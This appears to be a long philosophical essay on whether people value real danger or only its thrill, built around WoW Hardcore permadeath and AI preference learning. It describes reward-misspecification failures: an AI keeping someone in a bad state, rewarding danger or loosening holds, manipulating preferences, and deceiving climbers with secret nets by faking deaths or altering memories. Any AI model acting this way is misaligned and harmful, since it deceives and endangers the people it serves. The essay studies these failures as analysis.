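A player whose character dies in Hardcore can move it to an ordinary realm, one of the separate worlds in which people play, but she normally can't recover its place among the characters that have never died. This loss is permanent, yet most people could bear it far more easily than a broken leg, even though the leg may heal completely.

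Having one life also makes the task harder. A player with a 99 per cent chance of surviving each of twenty fights has an 18 per cent chance of dying in at least one. In the ordinary version, she could keep trying until she succeeded. Someone who wants a real win could therefore choose Hardcore without valuing permanent loss. Someone who wants excitement also has a reason to choose it. PCGamesN's *For the first time ever, Blizzard is rolling back WoW Classic hardcore* says that the excitement comes from the high stakes.

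In March 2025, some Hardcore players lost characters, regardless of their skill, when attackers overwhelmed the servers of Blizzard, the game's maker, with automated traffic. PC Gamer's *Blizzard plans to revive WoW Classic Hardcore characters 'at our sole discretion'* reports that most members of OnlyFangs, a team of well-known streamers, lost their characters during a group mission as a result. Blizzard Watch (2025) notes that nobody can prove whether the team was the target.

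Its leader, known as Sodapoppin, called off the project. He said he was not comfortable making people prepare for another mission only to face the anxiety, and probably the reality, of another attack. Like the mountaineers who avoid avalanches, he seems to have wanted a danger that people could do something about. Players could do little about an attack on the servers, much as with the lottery. If he had wanted as much risk of permanent loss as possible, the attacks should have made the game more attractive to him.

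Blizzard had previously refused to revive Hardcore characters, whatever had killed them. In *In Response to the DDoS Attacks*, which the company posted on 25 March, production director Clay Stone announced that it would revive characters lost in the attacks because the attackers had acted maliciously. It would still not revive those that died because of ordinary disconnections, delays or bugs. By 28 March, Blizzard had begun restoring characters as if they had never died, according to MeinMMO's *Blizzard changes rule for WoW Classic Hardcore* (2025).

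The players whose characters came back had something like the hidden net, because they played believing that death was final and learned about the rescue only after their characters had died. Players now know that a rescue is possible, but they can't rely on it, because Blizzard decides which disasters count. Starym, in *Classic Hardcore Character Restorations After July 21st DDoS Attack*, reports that Blizzard restored characters again after an attack on 21 July, this time on three North American realms, provided their owners had not moved them elsewhere.

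Players disagreed about the decision in March. In a reply to Stone that received 159 likes, one poster called such attacks a risk people take when they play Hardcore. Another, in a reply with 118 likes, argued that OnlyFangs did not deserve to lose its characters that way. Forum users may not be typical players, so the like counts don't show which opinion was more common among players.

Many critics complained that it was unfair for famous streamers to get help when other players had lost characters to earlier attacks or disconnections. A critic who says this may not value permanent loss at all, since Blizzard could satisfy her by reviving everyone. A player quoted by MeinMMO came closer to defending permanence. He accused Blizzard of breaking a promise to the Hardcore community and said that OnlyFangs had chosen to play during the attacks.

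Even that player might care only about the feeling. If people expect Blizzard to rescue them, they will be less afraid, so anyone who enjoys the fear has a reason to want strict rules. To find out whether that player also values permanence, we would need to know whether he would object to a rescue that no other player heard about.

Supporters replied that dying in an attack went against the spirit of Hardcore. One argued that the attackers probably enjoyed watching people lose characters forever, so restoring the characters would deny the attackers most of what they wanted. Bradford's account of failure also favours the supporters, because a player disconnected by an attack is like her runner stopped by a tornado, who has not failed.

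But the same argument applies to a player who dies because of an ordinary disconnection. PC Gamer suggests a practical reason for treating her differently: investigating every such report would be a nightmare. Blizzard may therefore base its rule partly on what it can check, and partly on which deaths it thinks players should accept.

In 2026, MeinMMO reported that a team called Rubycon had lost 40 characters at once to an old bug. When a player touched a control device while jumping, the game ended the fight and killed everyone. Many players thought Blizzard should revive the characters, but others argued that coping with the original game's bugs was part of the Hardcore experience. Players can learn to avoid a known bug, so surviving it depends more on skill than surviving an attack does.

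OnlyFangs planned one last attempt at the mission after Blizzard restored its members' dead characters. MeinMMO explains that the members did not want the attackers to stop them from finishing it. They evidently thought a win with restored characters was still worth having. That fits the view that people want a real win, although the members also had a large audience to entertain.

Blizzard continues to offer permanent character death. Connolly (2026) reports in *What Happens When Your Character Dies in World of Warcraft* that a Hardcore version of *World of Warcraft: Forever* is on its way. People evidently still want to play this way, but sales can't show whether they would be satisfied with a death that only seemed final.

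### An experiment with secret protection

People who came through safely do not choose between the hidden net and the unprotected climb in any of these cases. Researchers could create that choice in a game without putting anyone in danger.

Each player would take two characters with the same appearance and equipment through the same ten hours of a game. The researchers would tell her beforehand that death usually deletes a character for good, but that some characters have secret protection. A computer would randomly decide what would happen to each character if it died:

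- Restored: the character comes back at once.
- Locked: the character comes back after the player has spent ten hours with a replacement, which she then gives up.
- Deleted: the character never comes back, and the player spends ten hours building a replacement.

She would lose the same amount of time whether the character was locked or deleted, and she would end up with one character either way, but only deletion would be permanent.

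The researchers would then look at players whose characters had both survived. Each player could keep only one, and would tell the computer which kind to keep if the two had faced different fates. The computer would follow her instruction without revealing whether their fates had differed, and she could not work it out because the characters look the same. Her choice would not risk a future loss, and she would never be disappointed to discover that a character had been protected.

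The views make different predictions about which survivor she would keep.

| Fates if the characters had died | Only the feeling | The real win | Danger as part of the good | Permanent loss in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored or locked | No preference | No preference | Locked | No preference |
| Locked or deleted | No preference | No preference | Little or no preference | Deleted |
| Restored or deleted | No preference | No preference | Deleted | Deleted |

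If 400 players had no preference between two fates and answered at random, the share choosing either one would usually be between 45 and 55 per cent. A much larger majority would be unlikely to be due to chance. Some players might choose to have their character deleted because it sounds braver, so the researchers should keep the answers private. They could also ask each player how much of her payment she would give up to have her choice carried out.

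The researchers should include people who normally play the ordinary version, because Hardcore players have already shown they like the rules. They could then repeat the experiment with characters that took one hour or a hundred hours to build. If players gave up more money for the deleted character when it had taken longer to build, that would mean they care about how serious the possible loss is as well as whether it is permanent.

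## What an AI can learn about a taste for risk from human choices

In the game experiment, players would answer a question designed to reveal whether they value permanence. An AI system that serves people usually has less evidence, such as a record of the routes they took. Developers often use such records for preference learning, in which a program looks for a reward function that would make people's choices sensible. A reward function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

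In the common version that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, the program assumes that a person chooses A over B with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the total rewards of the two options. If the rewards are equal, she picks A half the time. If A is better by one unit, she picks it 73 per cent of the time, and if it is better by three, 95 per cent. The program adjusts the rewards until these probabilities match her actual choices as closely as possible.

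The method can work well on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a program that learned from 110 million Google Maps trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

A program can recommend flatter routes without knowing why people avoid hills, but the reasons matter when circumstances change. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives a legal example. American landowners traditionally had unlimited control of the air above their land. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress and the Supreme Court restricted that control, which made sense only if landowners had never much needed the air at flying height. Similarly, a record of dangerous climbs doesn't show whether the climbers would welcome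 a new kind of net.

### Four explanations of one choice

Suppose a woman spends every weekend on either a ridge or a valley path. The ridge has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing her, and the path is safe. She takes the ridge 73 per cent of the time, so the program calculates that the ridge is worth one unit more to her than the path.

Dying would be 10,000 units worse for her than coming home, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of it takes 10 units off the value of a route. Finishing either route normally earns her credit from her climbing club worth 10 units. Each of these explanations would account for her choices:

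- A better prize: the club gives her credit worth 21 for the ridge.
- A mistaken belief: she thinks the ridge is perfectly safe, and that falling rocks give the path a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing her.
- A liking for the thrill: the excitement of the ridge is worth 11 to her.
- A liking for being at risk: the danger itself is worth 11 to her, whatever she feels.

| Explanation | What the ridge seems worth to her | What the path seems worth to her |
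|---|---|---|
| A better prize | 21 − 10 = 11 | 10 |
| A mistaken belief | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| A liking for the thrill | 10 + 11 − 10 = 11 | 10 |
| A liking for being at risk | 10 + 11 − 10 = 11 | 10 |

The difference is always one unit, so a longer record of the same choice would not help, but the six offers would. The next table applies these offers to the ridge, using a lottery with one fatal ticket in a thousand. It assumes she believes the true odds when she hears them and that knowing about a net removes all the thrill.

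| Offer | Better prize | Mistaken belief | Thrill | Being at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gift | 21 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Simulation | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Hidden net | 21 | 10 | 21 | 10 |
| Known net | 21 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Unprotected climb | 11 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Lottery | −10 | −10 | 1 at most | 1 |

If she was mistaken about the danger, she will switch to the path once she knows the odds, because the ridge is then worth 0 to her and the path 10. If she likes the thrill, she will prefer the hidden net to the known one. If she likes being at risk, she will prefer the unprotected climb, worth 11 to her, to the hidden net, worth 10. If she does none of these things, she wants the prize. The lottery would then show whether she likes risk in any form or only as part of a climb. If she likes it only as part of a climb, a ticket is worth −10 to her.

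An AI that only observes people will never record the choice that would show whether they value being at risk or only the feeling of it. Someone would have to choose between climbing without a net and climbing above a net they don't know is there, and nobody can knowingly choose the second.

Beliefs are easier to separate from values. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) explains that choices between gambles with stated probabilities can show how much a person values the outcomes, whatever she believes about the rest of the world. Without such choices, a program may treat her mistake about the ridge as a liking for it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes, warns that a learned reward can reflect beliefs and constraints missing from the data.

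She may also take the ridge out of habit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if people's attention and habits can vary freely, any reward function can fit a given set of comparisons. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not solve this problem.

### Why behaviour does not reveal values by itself

The six offers separate the four explanations only if the woman chooses sensibly, given what she believes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case without that assumption. They describe a person by her reward function, which represents her values, and her planner, which turns those values into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the actions, not the reward function or the planner.

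If she chooses the unprotected climb over the hidden net, she may want danger and pursue it sensibly. She may instead hate danger and have a planner that always picks what she likes least, or value nothing and have a planner that produces these actions whatever the rewards are. All three descriptions can fit everything she does, including her responses to the six offers, so watching her in more situations cannot rule any of them out.

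Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest description of a person doesn't help us find the right one. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Changing a description on which she loves danger into one on which she hates danger and always chooses badly takes little more than two minus signs, so the two are about equally simple. The description on which she values nothing is among the simplest, because it doesn't have to separate her values from her biases.

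A realistic description is probably longer, because it has to account for details such as why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the results about simplicity assume a reasonable programming language.

Even when people are fully rational, one action can fit opposite goals. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and think, from her cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that his hand is even stronger. Her behaviour in other games might show which goal she has, but only to an observer who already makes assumptions about how people pursue their goals.

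Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for assumptions about which values people are likely to have, or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They connect this with Hume's argument that nobody can work out what ought to be from what is without extra assumptions. They think people must share many normative assumptions, because people often agree about who is being irrational.

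An AI can start with three modest assumptions about the woman on the ridge. Other things being equal, she would rather live than die. She chooses better when she knows the odds, and she doesn't systematically pursue what she hates. With these assumptions, the AI can use her responses to the offers to distinguish a wish for credit from a mistake or a love of thrills.

A liking for being at risk is harder to learn from choices, because people disagree about whether it is reasonable to care about danger that changes nothing a person does or feels. Suppose a climber prefers an unprotected climb to one with a hidden net. The program will count her choice as evidence of what she values if its developer assumes that caring about such danger is reasonable, but as an error, however often she repeats it, if the developer assumes it is not.

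### An attitude to risk and a desire for it

Early methods for learning from behaviour mostly assumed that people care only about average results. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) extended work by Majumdar and others that dropped this assumption. Ten people played a driving game in which they had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. From about a minute of each person's driving, the paper's program could imitate styles ranging from very cautious to indifferent to risk.

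One of the measures that Singh and colleagues describe averages only the worst cases. Suppose 5 journeys in 100 end in a crash with a loss of 100, and the rest have no loss. The average loss is 5. A cautious driver who considers only the worst tenth of journeys counts the loss as 50, and one who considers only the worst twentieth counts it as 100. Their measures range from ordinary averaging to considering only the worst case. None of them describes a driver who enjoys close calls, so the program would have to record her as someone who doesn't much mind a small gap.

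*Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) allowed for people who seek risk in some situations and avoid it in others. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) did too, using prospect theory, a psychological model in which people exaggerate small probabilities and usually care more about losses than about equal gains.

In one study, people stacked cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 but collapsed four times in five, so it was worth 21 points on average. Most of the 50 people who took part online chose the stable tower, and the ten people in the laboratory chose it in three quarters of trials. A robot that used prospect theory predicted these choices better, got in people's way less and helped them finish sooner.

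Kwon and colleagues call choosing the stable tower "suboptimal", although someone might reasonably give up one point on average to be sure of 20. They describe risk-seeking as a bias too. Their robot also had to be given the reward values and probabilities in advance. If someone built the unstable tower because she enjoyed the suspense, the robot could not distinguish her from someone who wanted the higher average score.

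Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, studied how such mismatches distort what a program learns. They simulated both a robot moving among pedestrians and the users who compared its possible actions. When the users followed prospect theory, a program that assumed expected utility made worse choices on their behalf than one that allowed for prospect theory. The expected-utility program apparently treated the users' way of weighing uncertainty as a difference in what they valued. When the users followed expected utility theory, this simpler program made better choices. Tung and colleagues have not yet tested the method on people.

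A simulation in Velez's blog post *Human and AI differences in decision making under risk* (2026) suggests a fifth explanation for the woman on the ridge. Simulated agents had to cross a grid beside a cliff, in a wind that could push them over. An agent that maximised its average reward always took the safe route. Another, based on prospect theory, took the risky route 28 per cent of the time, although nothing in its design gave danger any value. Velez had set its expectations close to the best result the risky route could offer, so the safe route counted as a loss.

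None of these methods separates an attitude to risk from a desire for it. An attitude to risk determines how heavily a chance of disaster counts against an option, while a desire for risk makes that chance count in the option's favour. A woman with a bold attitude to risk would still accept a net that changed only what happened if she fell. In prospect theory, replacing a death with a safe landing can never make a climb less attractive to her if her expectations stay the same. If she refused the hidden net, a program based on the theory would have to treat her refusal as random error or a dislike of nets.

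A developer could add a separate number for the value of danger, but the earlier example shows that a higher value for the prize or the thrill could explain the same choices. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) discusses how behaviour in a single setting only partly reveals someone's attitude to risk, and how researchers can design further settings to learn more. To identify a desire for risk, researchers would likewise need settings that change the danger but keep the experience the same.

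Describing the trait in words does not avoid the difficulty. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on controlling how AI language models behave, defines "recreational risk" as a willingness to accept physical danger for thrill, adventure or challenge. It sensibly excludes people who want money or don't know about the danger, but it covers both a woman who would be happy with a hidden safety net and one who wouldn't.

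### Learning a means as if it were an end

People accept many dangers only to get something else they want. A patient who agrees to risky surgery wants to be well, and would gladly take a pill instead. A program that learns from her choice may wrongly infer that she likes surgery itself.

Developers often ask people to compare short clips of behaviour. Marklund and colleagues explain that people tend to favour the clip that ends in a more promising position, but the common method for training a program on these choices assumes that people judge only what happens within the clip. If each clip shows a single step and people judge it by where it leads, the program learns to reward a situation for everything people expect to follow from it. With longer clips, it learns to reward a mixture of what is good now and what people expect later.

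Even a slight mixture can have terrible results. Marklund and colleagues prove this for an example with three situations, which can be retold as a story about climbing. A climber waits in a valley for good weather, which takes 200 days on average. She then spends a day crossing a dangerous slope, which she hates and values at −1. She spends the next day on the summit, which she values at 100, and then returns to the valley to wait again. On average, she gains 99 units every 202 days, or about 0.49 a day.

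Suppose a program plans her trips and has learned to assign a value of 5 to each day on the slope because the slope leads to the summit. It calculates that the full cycle is worth 105 units every 202 days, or about 0.52 a day, while staying on the slope is worth 5 a day. So it keeps her on the slope permanently, where each day is actually worth −1 to her, the worst life available to her.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make the mistake so harmful. First, a person can't often be in the best situations, like the summit. Second, some situation, like the slope, is much worse than average in itself but leads to something good and is easy to stay in or return to. If the climber could stay on the summit every day, the same program would take her there and the error would do little harm. The proof covers only the simple example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the problem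 to be more general.

In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. An AI with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Human therapists expose patients to thoughts that trigger their compulsions and ask them to resist for a minute, then for longer. An AI that had learned to value the exercise itself might repeat the one-minute version forever and never help the patient recover, since a cured patient would stop coming.

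An AI could make the same mistake about danger in general. Its records would show people crossing busy roads, agreeing to operations and climbing loose slopes, usually just before they got something they valued. If it learned to reward the danger itself, it might arrange risks that bring people nothing they value.

But correcting this mistake could lead to the opposite one. Marklund and colleagues divide goals into means and ends, which leaves out constitutive value, the value something has as part of a worthwhile whole. Ebert and Robertson think danger can have this kind of value. An AI that classed danger as only a means would remove it wherever it could, which might make a climb less worthwhile to the climber.

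People can also come to value what was once only a means. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts people have associated with past rewards and now value for their own sake. If so, a woman who has often felt triumphant after danger may have learned to value danger itself, in which case a program that treated danger as one of her ends would be correct.

### Whether asking people helps

An AI could also ask people what they want, including in cases that no record of behaviour covers. For example, it could ask a climber whether a completed climb would have meant less if there had been a hidden net.

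People's answers can also correct a misleading impression given by their choices. Sotala describes a test in which children receive the treats on the tray they do not point to. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and receive two, although they understand the rule. A program that used only their behaviour would infer that they wanted fewer treats, but a child could easily correct it.

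Adults' answers about danger are less reliable. A climber may tell her family that she goes for the scenery, and tell her friends that she loves the danger because it sounds brave. She may not know which is true. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people assess their own values differently when the same questions come in a different order. Wording could matter too. Many people would probably answer "Would you like to be protected from a fatal fall?" differently from "Would you like someone to secretly take the danger out of your climb?", even though both describe the hidden net.

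People also change their minds when they reflect. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about choices like Allais's and found that participants disagreed about which answer was rational. When the researchers argued for one of the answers, some participants switched. A climber might stop wanting real danger after hearing that catching what seemed to be the last train is still a triumph even if another train comes later. She may have discovered what she valued all along, or the argument may have changed her values. A developer who wants the program to rely on the climber's later answer is making another normative assumption.

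An AI that chooses which arguments a climber hears could also steer her. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system that shows people manipulative advertisements may conclude from their purchases that they really like the products. Similarly, if cautious customers are easier to satisfy, a system might talk the climber out of wanting danger and then record that she had never wanted it.

An AI learns most from people's answers when it can check them against each other and against their choices. Suppose a climber says in private that a hidden net would take something away from her climb. Suppose she gives the same answer under both wordings, and again a month later after hearing the best arguments on each side. In the game experiment, she also gives up part of her payment to keep the character that could have died permanently. To explain all this without supposing that she values the danger,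 the AI would have to assume she is irrational in some strange way. If her answers changed with the wording, she might not have a settled preference for the AI to find.

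## What an AI should be told to protect, and what to leave at risk

Even if an AI has good evidence that a climber wants to be in real danger, its developer still has to turn her wish into an instruction. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and gradually adopts those that earn the most reward. An ordinary reward function scores each action in the situation where it happens. But the climber's wish concerns a fall that would have killed her, and on a successful climb that fall doesn't happen.

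### Rewards for what could have happened

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call tasks of this kind modal. One of their examples is the instruction that a program always be able to return to its starting point. The program could obey without ever going back, so a record of where it went doesn't show whether it obeyed.

A modal reward function, R◇(s, a, τ), depends on the current situation *s*, the action *a*, and τ, which gives the probability of each possible next situation after each possible action. An ordinary reward function, R(s, a), leaves out τ. Because τ also covers actions the agent doesn't take, a modal reward can depend on what could have happened.

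Their Theorem 3 has two parts. In any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks all the program's possible ways of behaving exactly as the modal reward does. But no ordinary reward does this in every environment, unless the modal reward is "vacuous", meaning that its dependence on τ never makes a difference that an ordinary reward would miss. The first part holds because, when τ is fixed, a developer can work out R◇(s, a, τ) for each situation and action and use the results as an ordinary reward. The second part follows directly from the definition of "vacuous", so we still have to check whether the climber's wish is vacuous.

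Suppose an AI can hang a hidden net before a climber sets out. Its ordinary reward function gives 100 if she reaches the top, −10,000 if she dies and 0 if she falls and survives. One attempt in 200 ends in a fall, which is fatal without the net. The expected reward is 0.995 × 100 − 0.005 × 10,000, or 49.5, without the net and 99.5 with it, so the AI hangs the net. If she doesn't fall, the climb and the reward are the same with or without the net, so the reward doesn't measure what she thinks she has lost by having it there.

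Changing the three numbers would not help because, as with expected utility, bare ground can score best only if her death scores higher than her survival. An AI with that reward function would also let her die in other situations, such as choking at dinner.

A modal reward avoids this problem. Suppose it adds 60 whenever she makes the hard move where, according to τ, a slip would kill her. The climb above bare ground is then worth 109.5, and the climb above the net is still worth 99.5.

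### Listing the nets, and paying for danger

The first part of the theorem suggests an easy repair. If a net is the only possible protection on this face, the developer can write an ordinary reward that adds 60 for climbing where there is no net. That reward gives the same totals, 109.5 and 99.5.

Then someone invents a drone that can catch a falling climber. An AI that keeps one hidden still gets the 60 for climbing without a net, and no longer risks the penalty for her death. The climb with the hidden drone scores 159.5, so the reward now favours what the climber objected to.

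The developer can add drones and inflatable clothing to the list, but someone may always invent another kind of rescue. Any situation on the list could be deadly in one environment and harmless in another, and an ordinary reward must score it the same in both. The climber's wish is therefore not vacuous. Skalse and Abate also object that writing such a list requires detailed knowledge of the environment, whereas reinforcement learning is meant for environments that nobody has fully described.

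They also sketch a method that might work, but they have not implemented it. While learning its main task, the program also learns how well it could do certain other tasks from wherever it is. To keep it away from danger, the developer makes one of these tasks "reach an unsafe situation", with a reward of 1 that shrinks by 30 per cent for each step of delay. An unsafe situation one step away counts as 1, and one ten steps away counts as about 0.04. The developer subtracts the resulting value from the main reward.

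For the climber, the developer could add the number instead. If a drone made falls harmless, the program could learn that death was no longer close, and the bonus would shrink even if no one had listed drones in advance. The program would have to learn this in a simulation, because testing it with real falls would be unethical.

But rewarding possible death creates the opposite fault. A dangerous move in the example earns a bonus of 60 against an expected harm of 50, so the AI gains by choosing the route with the most dangerous moves, or by loosening the holds on an easy route. Skalse and Abate's measure would make this worse, because it reflects how quickly a person could die if someone tried to cause her death. The AI would earn a bonus for leaving her beside a motorway, where she could die very quickly.

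A safer instruction would limit what the AI may change instead of making danger its goal. It could, for example, forbid the AI to make a fall more or less harmful to the climber without her agreement. This would still leave a gap, because an AI that watches the climb and would catch her if she fell is a hidden safety net, even if it has changed nothing on the mountain. To leave her in danger, the AI has to be unable or unwilling to save her.

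### Whose attitude to risk the AI should act on

A person's wish to be at risk is different from an AI's own attitude to risk. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), for example, proposes training AI systems to prefer a certain $40 to a 50% chance of $100, to make them less likely to rebel.

An AI that makes decisions for other people also needs an attitude to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) compares two kinds of AI agent. A proxy represents its user, so it should take the risks she would take. A tool only has to get her good results, and its developer may set or limit its attitude to risk.

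They think the right choice depends partly on why people care about risk. If caution is only a strategy for getting what a person wants, an AI with a better strategy can serve her well. If she cares about the risks themselves, the AI should defer to her.

Clatterbuck and colleagues' test case is the hidden net in reverse. A cautious client discovers that her financial adviser secretly made a bet that could have lost all her retirement savings. The bet paid off, and she has slightly more money than a safer investment would have earned. He deprived her of something she values if she also cares about not being at risk, but not if she cares only about money. They separate this from the question of whether he wronged her, which may also depend on whether she consented.

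Someone who thinks the hidden net takes nothing from the climber can still say that the adviser wronged his client. But if they say the bet itself made things worse for the client, they accept that a danger can matter even when it changed nothing the client felt or received. They would then find it harder to dismiss the climber, who says the same about a danger she wanted.

Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that people may care about risk because of the distress or thrill it causes. That can't explain the client's complaint, because she didn't know about the bet and felt no distress. They also suggest that acting on their own attitudes to risk may be part of how people see themselves as agents. This could explain both complaints, because the adviser and the AI each made a decision about someone's life or savings in her place.

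An AI often won't know what a person wants. Buchak's principle is to assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk, unless we know the person has a different one. In her example, a woman driving a carpool finds that the seat belts in the back are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them with broken belts, but not to fix the belts and arrive late.

Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that caution can also harm people, for example when investing too timidly deprives them of a good chance of a richer retirement. This reply is weaker when the danger is death. If the AI mistakenly gives a climber a net, she can tell it not to bring one next time, but if it mistakenly leaves her without one, she may be dead. So Buchak's principle seems a good default when life is in danger, until the climber has made her wishes clear.

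### Four policies for a dangerous mountain

An AI that could make a mountain safe has at least four options. It could hang nets that everyone knows about, or hang them secretly. It could offer each climber a net and let her refuse. Or it could catch each climber who falls but permanently take away something less important than her life, such as the right to climb that mountain again. The table shows how much of the good would be present in a completed climb under each policy.

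| Policy | Only the feeling | The real win | Danger as part of the good | Permanent loss in particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open nets | Less | All | Part | Part |
| Secret nets | All, until she finds out | All | Part | Part |
| A net she can refuse | All, if she refuses | All | All, if she refuses | All, if she refuses |
| A lesser permanent loss | Depends on how much she fears it | All | Part or all | Part or all |

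A climber who wants only the feeling does best with secret nets. If she can refuse a net, she has to choose between her safety and her fear. A climber who wants a real win can accept the net and lose little or nothing. The third policy lets each climber act on her own view without requiring the AI to decide which view is correct.

Letting people refuse protection can still pressure those who would rather accept it. If climbers who refuse nets win all the admiration, others may feel they have to refuse too. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar pressure on Chicago roads, where traffic sometimes moves 20 miles an hour over the limit and cautious drivers speed up because going much slower than everyone else is dangerous.

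The fourth policy can be better than it looks. Suppose losing the mountain for life would be 200 units bad for the climber, and dying would be 10,000 units bad. Replacing death with the lesser loss reduces the expected harm from a fall from 50 to 1. The unprotected climb was worth 109.5, including 60 for the danger. With the lesser loss, the climb is worth 98.5 plus the value she gets from risking the mountain, so it is better if that value is more than 11. She could give up four fifths of the value she gets from deadly danger and still be better off. But someone who specifically wants to face death won't accept this substitute.

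The loss also has to be permanent. A ban that the AI could lift would last only as long as the AI kept its word, and Hardcore players have seen a company bring back characters it had said would stay dead. Burning the only copy of the climber's diaries as a penalty for falling would be more reliable, but it would harm her, so the AI would need her agreement first.

### The secret net as a deception

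Secret nets would save one life in every 200 attempts, and on some views no climber would be missing anything. But the climbers would be making decisions based on a false belief. One might turn back just below the top because she wrongly thinks the last move could kill her. Another might write farewell letters to her children the night before the climb.

The hidden net would also be hard to keep secret. A climber who fell into it would know it existed, and to stop her telling anyone, the AI would have to persuade her to lie, hide her away or alter her memory. Even if it succeeded, it would also have to fake deaths, because people would notice that nobody was dying. A thousand attempts should lead to about five deaths, and the chance of none is less than 1 per cent.

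Once people found out about the secret nets, climbers would be less afraid, and the nets would have the same effect as ones they had been told about. People would also have less reason to believe the AI about other dangers. A climber who wanted to go without a net could no longer rely on the AI's promise that there wasn't one, and a driver might ignore its warning that a bridge was unsafe.

If the climber had told the AI not to protect her, it would overrule a decision about her own life by secretly hanging a net, even if nobody ever found out. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe paternalism as interfering with someone's autonomy without her consent because one believes it will benefit her. Secretly hanging the net fits that description. They allow that an emergency can justify such interference when there is no time to ask, but an AI that hangs a net beforehand has time to ask, and it avoids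 asking only because she might say no.

The AI could instead ask her to agree to some secrecy. For instance, she might let it toss a coin before each climb and hang a net if the coin lands heads, without telling her the result. She would believe, correctly, that her chance of dying was one in 400. This keeps much of the fear, halves the danger and deceives nobody. It would better suit a climber who wants the feeling than one who wants the danger, because half her climbs would be safe without her knowing which.

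### The dignity of risk

Caregivers have long faced a similar question about well-meant protection. In *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*, whose title uses the language of its time, Perske (1972) argued that people with intellectual disabilities need their "fair and prudent share" of risk. He wrote that there can be "a dehumanizing indignity in safety", and thought overprotection held back their development and lowered them in other people's eyes.

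One of Perske's examples is a ten-year-old boy who wandered away from an institution and got lost in the woods in freezing weather. Two teenage residents asked to join the search, and the staff took some time to approve their request. The two teenagers found him. Perske adds that another 75 teenagers at the institution could have helped too, if the staff had not been so used to keeping them from risk.

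Perske also describes youth clubs in Stockholm whose members had to find their own way home from unfamiliar parts of the city. On a day out, the leaders might be "called away" so that the members had to manage alone. The excuse may have been false, but by his account the members really were on their own. Like Outward Bound's pupils, they would probably have learned just as much if the leaders had secretly stayed to watch.

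Perske might still object to the hidden leaders. He wanted people with disabilities to face "real risk in a real world" and to be seen as capable of courage. Leaders who secretly kept watch would still treat the members as people who couldn't be left alone. An AI that hung a secret net under a competent climber would treat her the same way.

Perske defends ordinary risks that match a person's abilities, like those that other workers take, but his argument doesn't show that danger is good in itself. At one Swedish workshop, a foreman taught deaf men to watch their lathes because they couldn't hear when a machine was about to break. Nothing in the example suggests that better guards would have made the lathes worse. Garland-Thomson (2022), in *What Du Bois and I Know About Dignity of Risk*, interprets the risk that Perske defends as the exercise of autonomy. On this reading, the dignity of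 risk gives a climber the right to refuse a net, but it doesn't make the climb better if she does.

*Institutional contexts structure wellbeing-relevant psychosocial opportunities in residential disability services*, a recent study of disability homes in Romania, contrasts support that fits an individual resident's needs with restrictions on everyone, such as locked gates and mandatory escorts. An AI that put nets under all climbers because some wanted them would be restricting everyone in the same way.

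*Community-engaged intervention mapping for developing the DIGNITY program* describes nursing home residents and staff negotiating safeguards against both extreme risk-taking and extreme caution. An old man who wants to walk to the shops alone, for example, might agree to carry a phone. An AI could negotiate in the same way. If a climber refused a net, it could offer her a weather warning.

Developers may have their own reasons to prefer too much protection. Murray, Gillis and colleagues (2025), in *Developing Dignity of Risk Education*, collected more than 600 surveys from health care staff in Nova Scotia. Most of the staff knew little or nothing about the dignity of risk, but most thought putting it into practice was at least moderately important. They said the obstacles included an excessive focus on safety and a fear of liability. An AI company could also fear liability, because a family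 might sue it over a death that its system could have prevented, while hardly anyone would sue because the system had made an adventure tame.

### Danger where an AI could always help

A mountain far from any hospital is dangerous today because nobody can reach an injured climber in time. A sufficiently capable AI could, so the danger would remain only if people chose to keep it. Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world in which AI has solved every practical problem. His website calls this condition "post-instrumental", because no practical purpose requires human effort.

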